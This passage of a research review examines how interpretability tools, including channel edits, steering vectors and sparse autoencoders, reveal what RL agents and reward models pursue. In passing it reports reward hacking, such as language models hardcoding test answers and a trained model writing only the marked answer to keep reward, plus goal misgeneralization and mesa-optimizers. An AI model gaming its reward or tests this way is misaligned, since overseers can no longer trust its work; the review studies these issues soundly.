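The cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese channels, as expected. But replacing those channels with activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place still changed behavior more than replacing other channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is somewhat weaker than it should be if the channels depended only on the cheese's position. They suggest they may have picked channels that strongly influence behavior in general. Averaging over every square also dilutes the effect, since the agent has no real choice at most of them.

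### Redirecting the agent

If a high activation in channel 55 represents cheese, adding one should attract the agent. The researchers set a single activation in that channel to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer alone. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to draw the agent to some places, particularly those far from the route to the top right corner.

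To compare different edits, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated how readily the agent would go straight to each square. Their measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the way:

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the nth root keeps the measure from falling just because a path is long. If the probabilities at four steps are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the result is 0.62. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all the target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. On a ten-step path, 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of reaching the target without a pause or wrong turn, and 0.695 means a 2.6% chance.

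Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has further mechanisms for seeking cheese, much as Hilton and colleagues concluded that their network had other buzzsaw detectors. The edits may also have been too crude, because each put the same value at a single point in every edited channel, whereas real cheese produces a different pattern in each. Even editing every relevant channel might therefore have had less effect than real cheese.

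The researchers also made edits without choosing individual channels. They recorded the layer's activations for a maze with and without cheese and subtracted one from the other to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did not make it more likely. They similarly made a "top-right vector" by comparing the original maze with one that had an open path further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away.

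If each vector simply controlled the strength of a goal, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. The cheese vector seems to depend on location, since a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This doesn't settle whether the vector changes what the agent seeks or only where the agent detects cheese.

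In some mazes, the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner. The researchers have no vector for these other destinations, because building one requires a pair of mazes that differ in the relevant property, and nobody knows what that property is.

### A second look at the mazes

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network from the same experiments by displaying its activations as images. In the first convolutional layer, they saw responses to walls, paths and corners, but none specific to the mouse or the cheese. In a later layer, some channels responded specifically to the mouse, but none to the cheese alone. They suggest that the network may recognize cheese only in deeper layers, or that it made little use of the cheese because the cheese was always in much the same area during training.

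They also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence an output. In one maze, the map was bright near the cheese, but the agent first moved away from it, toward the top right. A bright region marks something that influences the agent, which may not be what the agent is trying to reach. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite a 2019 study by Atrey and colleagues, which argues that saliency maps cannot explain an agent's behavior without experiments that change the scene.

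### Channels for directions

A later student project examined the final layers of the maze network that Mini and colleagues had studied. It began with two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up in one and right in the other to reach the cheese. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes. In other mazes too, the sum of its activations was usually high when the route to the cheese led up.

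When the cheese was in the top right region, as in training, and the total at a decision square was above 30, the cheese was almost always up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time after a high total but usually missed the cheese. A similar channel, 73, seemed to mean "go right". When this channel was high and the cheese was outside its usual region, the mouse went right 98% of the time, although the cheese was in that direction only 33% of the time.

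"Path to the cheese" and "go up" would have fit channel 121 equally well on the training mazes. The unusual mazes showed that "go up" fit better, just as moving the coin in CoinRun distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

To check that the channel affected behavior, the student set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up seldom helps. The mouse reached the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. It succeeded in 157 mazes where it had failed before, and failed in 35 where it had succeeded. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upward, but it doesn't mean the mouse became more interested in cheese, because weakening an upward push would help it reach anything in that corner.

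Trim and Grayston tested a maze in which the mouse could go up or take a route to the left that led toward the corner. It chose left with 96% probability, so it was not simply following a preference for "up". Channel 121 may therefore carry the result of an earlier calculation about the route. The student hypothesized that many such channels each promote certain actions and that the final layers combine them. The project did not explain why some of the channels respond to the route to the corner.

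### What the investigators were able to see

Many of the features researchers found have ordinary names, including coins, buzzsaws, enemies, walls, the location of the cheese, and "go up". Others are harder to name. The CoinRun agent has a feature for coins that also responds to high speed, and one of the maze agent's last channels seems to represent "down or left". The later layers of the CoinRun network contain combinations of objects that Hilton and colleagues could not interpret.

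So many of the features had names partly because of how the investigators searched. Mini and colleagues were looking for cheese when they inspected the 128 channels, and the student chose a pair of mazes that differed in the route to the cheese. These methods can confirm a suspected concept but are unlikely to reveal one the investigator has not considered. NMF is better at this because it finds patterns before anyone labels them, but it keeps only a small number of patterns. Hilton and colleagues found that when an unusual event caused extreme outputs, a significant part of the attribution often lay outside those patterns.

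After a week of looking at mazes, the student noticed a feature that investigators might miss. The maze generator makes every square with two even coordinates a corridor and every square with two odd coordinates a wall. The mouse can therefore move only horizontally from a square where just the column number is odd, and only vertically from one where just the row number is odd. The network might process these two kinds of square differently, but few people would think to include "column number is odd" in a list of features.

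Sparse autoencoders could help with this, but evaluating them against human-defined concepts can bring back the same limitation. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains one on an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which a player sorts shapes into buckets. It scores the features by how precisely they match concepts such as the chosen shape or bucket, and by how many of the relevant decisions they cover. A feature that matches none of these concepts doesn't affect the score, however much the agent depends on it. The training also rewards features that predict the agent's action preferences, which helps preserve what matters for behavior but encourages the kind of feature that can explain any policy without identifying a goal.

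### A test for missing features

Mini and colleagues replaced the cheese channels to test whether they carry only the cheese's location. An investigator could test whether they carry all the information about that location by replacing the other channels instead. This would require two mazes with identical walls, one with cheese at A and the other with cheese at B. The investigator would run the agent in the first maze, keep the activations of its 11 cheese channels, and replace those of the other 117 channels with activations from the second maze. No connection bypasses this layer, so information about the location must pass through its 128 channels. If the 11 channels carry all of it, the agent should behave as it does when the cheese is at A. If the agent is attracted to B, some of the other channels also carry the location.

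An investigator would test a whole reward basis the same way. They would rebuild a layer's activations from the chosen features, replace whatever those features leave out with activations from an unrelated level, and compare the agent's action probabilities with the original ones. Besides ordinary levels, the test should include levels with moved or recolored objects and levels that an automated search has selected because the two sets of probabilities differ the most.

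Two restrictions keep the test from being too easy. The list of features must be much shorter than the list of activations, because all 128 channels together would pass automatically. The layer must also come before the action is largely determined, because a few direction channels near the output could reproduce the agent's choices without showing what it was responding to. If the action probabilities still match under both restrictions, the features are complete for the levels tested, even if some have no name.

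## Is a goal stored as a separate feature at all?

A reward basis can include everything an agent responds to and still have no feature for its goal. A sparse autoencoder analyzes activations, so it would not show a tendency to approach coins if that tendency is built into the weights of the later layers. In an agent that always seeks coins, even an activation that represented this goal would have the same value in every state, and the autoencoder could absorb it into its decoder's fixed offset instead of learning a feature for it.

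An investigator can still express the goal with a fitted weight on "coin reached", but this assumes that one set of weights describes the agent in every situation. Some researchers doubt that trained agents work this way.

### Tendencies that depend on the situation

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target. His argument starts from how training changes a network. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each action changes the weights θ by

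Δθ = α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the total reward that follows the action, α is the step size, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that most increases the action's probability. The reward only scales the update, and the network need not receive it as an input. If an agent gets a reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as a habit of grabbing trash-like objects near the center of its view. Turner concludes that we should not read the reward function as a description of what the agent wants.

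*Two notions of a goal* applies a related distinction, between a target state and a success metric, to Turner's claim. An agent whose weights are fixed still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback. It could therefore steer toward a target state without representing the metric used to train it.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Turner proposed in 2022, extends this to values. *Shard theory* recounts their example of a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the juice pouch, then to move around to find it, and then to model where it might be. On this view, a person's values are a collection of such tendencies, or shards, each triggered by particular circumstances. The values of an AI system trained by reinforcement learning may be similar.

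If the tendencies are separate enough, no reward function will fit them. Suppose an agent chooses between two objects that are equally far away. It takes the coin over the gem 90% of the time, the gem over the key 90% of the time, and the key over the coin 90% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the log odds of each choice equal the difference between the two objects' rewards. Around the cycle, these differences must add up to zero:

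[R(coin) − R(gem)] + [R(gem) − R(key)] + [R(key) − R(coin)] = 0

But each 90% preference has log odds of ln 9, or 2.20, so the observed total for the three preferences is 6.59. No reward based on the objects' features can produce this total. The investigator could let the reward depend on which pair is available, but that reward would not predict the agent's choice when all three objects are available.

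Some experiments suggest that small agents have separate tendencies. Mini and colleagues conclude that their maze network pursues several goals depending on context, and that these goals are redundant and distributed. In a preliminary test of Wentworth's idea of retargeting the search, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* did not find a goal-directed reasoning process to redirect, only reflexes specific to particular goals, which could be partly redirected.

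The order of training may also leave an agent with more than one tendency. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences of one or more tasks and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Goals that agents learned early could persist and influence later ones. Salient features also strongly affected how the agents generalized.

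None of these studies reports a cycle of preferences, and behavior that changes with the situation is weaker evidence than a cycle. A single reward that included both the cheese and the corner, discounted by distance, would also send the maze agent to different places in different mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents seemed to prefer color in one test and shape in another, but a single feature, brightness in the green grid, explained much of the pattern. An investigator with the wrong feature list can therefore mistake one tendency for several.

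### The case for explicit goals

The opposing view is that only simple agents work this way, and that capable planners will represent their goals explicitly. Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search depends on something like this view. The idea also comes from 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on mesa-optimizers, trained systems that themselves pursue goals through internal reasoning.

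The main argument is that a planner has to rank the outcomes of several sequences of actions, including outcomes unlike any it met in training. Habits tied to familiar circumstances may give no ranking, or several that conflict. An agent that applies one standard to every plan can handle these cases, and training on sufficiently varied tasks should favor such an agent. Critics of shard theory have complained that it neglects how a coherent agent develops from a collection of tendencies. They have also asked for a mathematical definition of a shard, without which nobody can say which parts of a network belong to one.

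Turner's claim about reward is also disputed. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Critics also point to language models that exploit flaws in their scoring. Turner replies that a model that hardcodes the answers to a programming test has found an unintended way to pass, which is different from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. But he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins.

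The two sides are closer on planning than this dispute suggests. Turner limited his argument to methods that train a policy directly, without a model of the environment. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches over all possible futures, would maximize reward, and he suspects that whether an agent does so depends on how much of its computation is search when it acts. Results from a CoinRun network that chooses each action from a single image are therefore weak evidence about agents that plan.

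### Wanting the cheese or knowing where it is

Mini and colleagues redirected their maze agent by editing channels that track the cheese. When Turner and his collaborators first posted these results, they described one channel as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter objected that the channel might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should first change the agent's beliefs about the maze.

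One of the researchers replied that a motivation has to consist of ordinary computations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the network that attracts the agent to some region of the maze, which depends on where the cheese is if there is any. On this definition, changing where the agent locates the cheese also changes its motivation. Another reply was that the channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

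The first reply settles what the researchers meant, but an investigator still needs to distinguish goals from beliefs to predict behavior. The commenter pointed out that editing beliefs would not reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans, and the researchers agreed. For example, a thief and a guard may share a belief about where a diamond is. Changing that belief would send both to the same new place, the thief to steal the diamond and the guard to protect it.

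The "cheese vector" raises the same question. If subtracting it only hid the cheese from the agent, the agent should have behaved as it does in a maze without cheese. It did in some mazes but not in others. The edit may have had side effects, or the vector may contain more than the cheese's location.

A better test would use an agent that sometimes approaches cheese and sometimes avoids it. Researchers could train one in mazes where the background color shows whether the cheese is food or poison. They would then replace the activations in the cheese channels with those from a maze where the cheese is at square A, and leave the background unchanged.

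| What the edited channels carry | On food levels | On poison levels |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that the cheese is at A | The agent goes to A | The agent stays away from A |
| An attraction to A | The agent goes to A | The agent goes to A |

A second edit should then make the agent avoid the cheese instead of approaching it, wherever the cheese is, without changing the output of a probe for the cheese's location. An activation that passed this second test would be a good candidate for a goal feature.

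The original agent never had a reason to avoid cheese, so its network may not separate a belief about where the cheese is from an attraction to it. The agent's value estimate offers a weaker test. If the channels carry a belief, placing false cheese next to the mouse should raise the estimate of future reward as well as attract the mouse. If they carry an attraction that affects only the policy, the estimate would not change.

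### One set of channels for four targets

Researchers can also separate goals from locations by studying an agent with several targets, because an object can stay in place while the agent switches targets. A 2026 master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied such an agent in Heist, a maze game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks, and then reaches a gem. The student trained a network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels.

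The student first placed the agent in a T-shaped maze and recorded the network's activations as the agent walked toward an object. At every step, the student swapped in each of the four objects without changing anything else. The same channels responded to all four, and their average activations rose and fell together along the route, with correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in a later one. The objects differed mainly in how strongly they activated the channels.

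The next experiment used a maze with four arms, one object in each and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any object. The student added the same number to every activation in a layer and recorded which one the agent collected.

| Layer | Number added | Object | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layer (conv4a) | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Later layer (conv4a) | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
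| Later layer (conv4a) | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| Early layer (conv2a) | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| Early layer (conv2a) | +0.40 | Gem | 12% |

The agent still navigated well after most of these edits. That fits a shared navigation process with an adjustable target better than four independent habits, so it is also some evidence against a simple version of shard theory. However, the student could not predict which number would select which object.

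Recordings of whole episodes suggest why adding an offset works. Strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and these activations moved close to zero as it collected each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. A positive offset therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key comes next.

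The offset may leave the agent's goals unchanged but alter its beliefs, so that it acts as if it had already collected the blue key. The explanation also does not account for the negative offset, which should have made the game look less advanced but sent the agent to the red key instead.

In another edit, the student set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero, which is within the normal range, and the agent went to the fourth arm every time. After the student shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever they contained. The negative values therefore seem to mark places worth visiting. The student also describes them as suppressing future targets, but if they did, setting them to zero should have made the agent more likely to enter the edited arms.

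### Why a weighted sum misses a level

A toy example shows what a code of this kind does to a linear reward. Suppose a single SAE feature has a strength of 1 when the agent reaches the blue key, 2 for the green key and 3 for the red key, and the agent currently wants the green one. With a weight of w, the three rewards are w, 2w and 3w. A positive weight makes red the best key, a negative weight makes blue the best, and a weight of 0 makes them equal. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the predicted probability of choosing green is

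1 / (e⁻ʷ + 1 + eʷ)

This is never more than one third. If the agent takes the green key 94% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time, the best weight is 0. The agent then appears indifferent, and the loss is 1.10 nats per choice, compared with 0.27 for a correct model.

Adding the square of the feature solves this case. Four times the strength minus its square gives rewards of 3, 4 and 3, so green scores highest. But the agent's goal changes to a different key later in the game. Number the keys from 1 to 3, and let k be the number of the key the agent reaches and c the number of the key that is its current goal. In a weighted sum of k and c, the c term is the same for every key the agent could reach, so the sum always favors the same key. The reward 2kc − k² is highest when k equals c, but the investigator has to include the product kc and the square k² in the list of features.

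The student trained five sparse autoencoders on each of two layers, each with four times as many units as the layer had channels. When the rebuilt activations replaced the originals, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for one layer and 102% for the other. There was no separate unit for each target. Individual units could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on how strongly the student activated each unit.

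This shows that a dictionary can preserve nearly all of an agent's performance and still be a poor basis for a linear reward. It is weaker evidence that the network does not represent each target separately, because sparse autoencoders are biased toward this result. In a standard sparse autoencoder, a unit's activation can only increase or only decrease along a single direction in activation space. If the targets differ only by their level along that direction, no unit can respond to the middle level and ignore those on either side. The sparsity penalty also does not reward splitting one direction into several copies.

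Linear probes identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy in one of the two layers. Such probes can work whether targets are stored as separate directions or as different levels of a single value. If the level is x, a probe that gives target k a score of kx − k²/2 will choose the whole number nearest x. The first layer had specialized channels, including five that detected blue keys with more than 90% accuracy. So the network has separate features for some objects, but mixes them before the layers that identify the current target.

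The student cautions that the study covers one game and one small architecture, and that most of the results come from a single point in training. The overall pattern also appeared at other points, but the roles of particular channels changed. Most of the successful edits to individual channels and SAE units used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, and the offsets put the network in unusual states too, so these interventions may not work through the process that normally selects the target.

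### A network that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and a wrong push can make the level impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of its rules. The network updates its memory several times before each move, and the researchers inspected all 96 channels of that memory by hand.

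| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 |
| Future path of the agent | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | 8 |
| Locations, mainly of targets | 8 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

Most of these channels hold plans. A "right" channel that is active at a square marks a plan to push a box right from there. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels in the same way, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. Editing the channels for box and agent paths made the agent switch to an action the researchers had chosen in 88.1% of cases.

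The network builds a plan from both ends. Some of its weights start short path segments at the boxes and targets, and others extend these one square at a time. The second group encodes how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other. The researchers used this account to help the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solve a 40 × 40 level. They did this by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

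Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer. In their talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they state the larger aim of telling whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. Their case that the network plans is strong, but they claim to have found only "sort of a value function". The path activations resemble one because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. They found channels that encode the targets' locations, but none labeled as wanting boxes on targets. The preference for targets seems to lie largely in the weights that start paths there.

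The preference for short solutions is even harder to find in the activations. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, so an investigator who watched it play would probably infer that it dislikes long paths. But the strength of a path channel does not reflect the length of the plan. The agent usually chooses the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The agent's concept is closer to "connects first" than to "shorter", and a reward with a penalty per step would mispredict that choice.

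An agent that plans explicitly can therefore keep its goal in the process that builds its plans. This is evidence that planning does not require a separate goal feature, at least in an agent with one permanent goal. Such an agent never has to switch goals, so training does not favor storing the goal where it could change.

The same limit applies to *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*. Its shape-sorting agent tries a move that fits one of two hidden rules and switches to the other rule if the game rejects the move. One SAE feature is active when the agent opens an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that is correct about half the time. This feature describes a tactic for one situation, much as shard theory predicts. But the aim of clearing the board with few mistakes is the same in every episode, so the autoencoder had no variation to learn a feature for it from.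 The study also did not edit the features to test what they cause.

### A result that would decide the matter

To test decisively whether a goal is stored as a separate feature, researchers need agents whose goal changes while their surroundings stay the same. They could train Sokoban or Heist agents with an on-screen symbol that specifies which object to collect, and add new objects and obstacles until the levels require real planning. On half of the levels, they would look for one small edit to the agent's activations, within their normal range, that changes the target from the blue key to the green key. Probes for the objects' locations and for progress through the level would have to give the same readings before and after the edit.

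They would then apply the same edit to the other half, where reaching the green key takes different moves and sometimes a detour away from it. If the agent plans a sensible route to the green key on nearly all of these levels, it has an explicit goal that an investigator can include in a reward basis, even if the edit changes the strength of an activation instead of switching on a separate unit. If each kind of level needs its own edit, and the agent's choices between pairs of objects form cycles, then the agent has a set of tendencies that no single reward will describe. Repeating the test on agents of increasing planning ability would address the larger disagreement over whether capable planners come to represent their goals explicitly. It would be hard to maintain that they do if the share of levels on which one edit works did not rise with planning ability.

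## Do SAE features describe what reward models and language models pursue?

An investigator has to infer what a maze agent values from where it goes. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. It is easier to study because its output is the score itself, so there are no plans or beliefs to separate from the values. An investigator can propose a list of features and weights, add up the weighted features for any answer, and compare the total with the model's score.

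A reward model does not act, so it "pursues" something only in a loose sense. Developers use its scores to train a language model, which may learn to pursue something other than what the reward model scores highly, just as the CoinRun agent did not learn to pursue the coin.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt x, in which an annotator preferred the answer y_c to the answer y_r. The reward model r learns by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss:

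L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))]

Here σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores into the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 3 points higher, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05.

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1, so training a reward model amounts to inverse reinforcement learning on the annotators. It has some of the same ambiguities. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the data contain no information about how annotators value a property that never differs between the two answers in a pair.

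### SARM: a reward model built from SAE features

An early attempt to look inside such a network, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a model with 7 billion parameters to find the features most responsible for changes in its reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, went further and made the features part of the reward model. They built their design, called SARM, in three steps:

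1. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using 50 million sequences of web text. They used only the activations at the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features of whole passages rather than single words.
2. They discarded the layers above the middle and connected the SAE's encoder to a linear layer. The score is r = Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the end of the answer and wᵢ is its weight.
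3. They trained the result on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. This adjusted the weights and the remaining layers of the language model, but left the encoder fixed.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The score is exactly the sum of their contributions, so the features and weights describe it completely. However, half a language model determines when each feature is active, and the features and weights don't explain how.

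RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models give better answers higher scores in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The largest SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model, and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Its advantage over the Skywork model came largely from the ties category, where it scored 79.6 against 71.7. It scored lower on safety, 91.3 against 94.2. The baseline scores came from a public leaderboard, so the models also differ in size and training. Still, making the score a sum of SAE features evidently did not reduce accuracy much.

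High accuracy does not show that the features are meaningful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, still slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 67.8. One likely reason is that the layers below the encoder keep learning and can adapt to whatever directions it reads. Because these layers change, a feature may also respond to different text in the finished reward model than it did in the original language model.

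GPT-4o labeled the features from passages that activated them in the finished model. Four examples show how the labels and weights line up:

| Label | Weight | One of the passages that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The boxed answer to a chemistry problem |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An offer to answer further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
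| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

The weights have the signs most people would hope for, but some of the passages fit their labels poorly. A passage offering to answer more questions is polite rather than ethical, and one giving advice about aliases is not derogatory. Zhang and colleagues' passages for a feature labeled "Profanity" include a description of a robot that swears a lot and someone's decision to stop swearing. A negative weight on this feature would lower the score of both.

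### Changing one weight

To test whether the features can be used to control scores, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of preferred answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while the scores of all other answers hardly changed.

Part of this result follows from the formula, because multiplying wᵢ by c changes the score by (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. The experiment therefore tests where the feature is active, which seems to be mainly in safe answers. But the group of "other answers" combined unsafe answers to safety prompts with answers to every other kind of prompt. A rise in the scores of unsafe answers could be hard to see in such a large group, and it would matter because the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the gap between the safe and unsafe answers to one prompt.

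*SparseRM* (2025) also computes a score from SAE features, but uses only those most strongly related to a preference. In a test of truthfulness on Gemma 2 9B, four of the top ten features had labels directly related to judging whether a statement is correct, including "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". The other six features also helped to distinguish the preferred answers, but their labels were less closely related to truthfulness.

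### SAFER: testing features by changing the data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two ordinary reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They then trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the activations three-quarters of the way through each network.

For each feature i, they added up its activations over all the preferred answers (hᵢ⁺) and all the rejected ones (hᵢ⁻), and computed a contrast score:

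sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features, and it prevents rare features from ranking highly by chance. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets a score of 0.4. A feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but gets only 0.02.

GPT-4o rated the highest-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that received a 5. They used these features to rank the preference pairs by how much safer the preferred answer appeared than the rejected one. Then they swapped the labels of the top-ranked pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. If the features had nothing to do with safety, this should have done no more damage than swapping labels at random.

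The table shows the results for the smaller model, which originally scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat. The "score gap" method used the reward model's own scores to choose which pairs to swap.

| How the pairs were chosen | Share swapped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| Score gap | 0.5% | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| SAE features | 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| At random | 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 |
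| Score gap | 5% | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| SAE features | 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Swapping about 500 pairs chosen using the features lowered the safety score by 9 points and left the chat score almost unchanged. The larger model showed the same pattern. The features identify the pairs that matter most for learning about safety.

The features also helped clean the data. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised the smaller model's safety score to 94.2. The gain is modest, since removing random pairs gave scores from 91.2 to 93.0.

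However, the experiment does not show that the original reward model used these features to compute its score. Shi and colleagues used the features to sort data and then measured what other reward models learned from it. A simple program that looked for refusals might have sorted the pairs just as well, but neither of the two comparison methods was such a program. To test whether the original model used the features, they would need to remove the features from its activations and measure how its scores changed.

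### What annotators reward

An investigator can also skip the reward model and apply an SAE directly to the preference data. Movva, Milli and colleagues did this for seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026). For each pair of answers, they used a general-purpose network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a small SAE on these differences. It has 32 features, and an average of four are active for each pair. Finally, they used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the annotators' choices when the difference in length between the answers is held fixed.

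The results include preferences that an investigator might not have thought to list. Users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an answer that refused a request, and 19 points more likely to choose one with headings, lists or bold text. In another dataset, emphasizing sustainable options reduced an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points. Changing the labels of harmful LMArena examples greatly improved scores on a safety benchmark without reducing general performance.

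Movva and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how much of the annotators' preferences the features capture. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The short list of features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, so it captures about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. More of the missing third was lost in the embeddings than in the SAE, which kept 84% of the embeddings' improvement.

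Some annotators had explained why they preferred an answer. Their explanations matched at least one of the four active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. This suggests that the features describe people's reasons, although Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features may only correlate with the choices. The features also come from the network that produced the embeddings, so a reward model trained on the same comparisons could rely on different distinctions that lead to similar choices.

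The method also shows which preferences a dataset can measure. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values, answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment gave people the same instructions but asked one language model for four answers with diverse values, so the answers differed more in content. An investigator can check for such differences before paying anyone to label the data.

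### Following a language model through training

A language model that has learned from a reward is a policy, so studying its features is closer to the original problem of inferring an agent's goal. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains probes on sparse features of such models to estimate the feedback they learned, and compares the estimates with the real feedback. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks how the features change.

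They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, as it learned to solve math problems. It received a reward only when its answer was correct and appeared inside a required marker. The researchers saved 13 versions of the model over 600 training steps and trained one SAE on their combined activations. Because all versions share this SAE, feature 4974 refers to the same direction in each of them. Its drift is the change in its average activation from the first version to the last.

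About ten features in a late layer accounted for most of the change. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, and weakened features for the people, objects and units in the problems. The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
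|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the main effect of training. The abstract gives the recovered share as around 80%, but by these figures it is 114% for answers that were correct and in the required format, with wide margins of error. When the strength of the edit was doubled, the model could solve almost nothing.

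Most of the early improvement therefore came from presenting answers in the required form. Du and colleagues also tested a related model. When it always chose the most likely next word, it solved 29 problems only after training. The original model solved all 29 at least once when it had 64 random attempts at each. Longer training did improve the reasoning somewhat, raising the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, from 30% to 41%.

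These features describe how the model's behavior changed, but an investigator can infer little from them about what the model pursues. A model that pursues correctness, one that pursues a high score and one that uses the required marker out of habit could all have stronger formatting features. In one heavily trained run, answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only the marked answer. On new problems, the same model still wrote solutions of normal length. An investigator could not predict from a list of formatting features whether the model would write a full solution or only the marked answer on an unfamiliar problem.

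### What a fixed dictionary can miss

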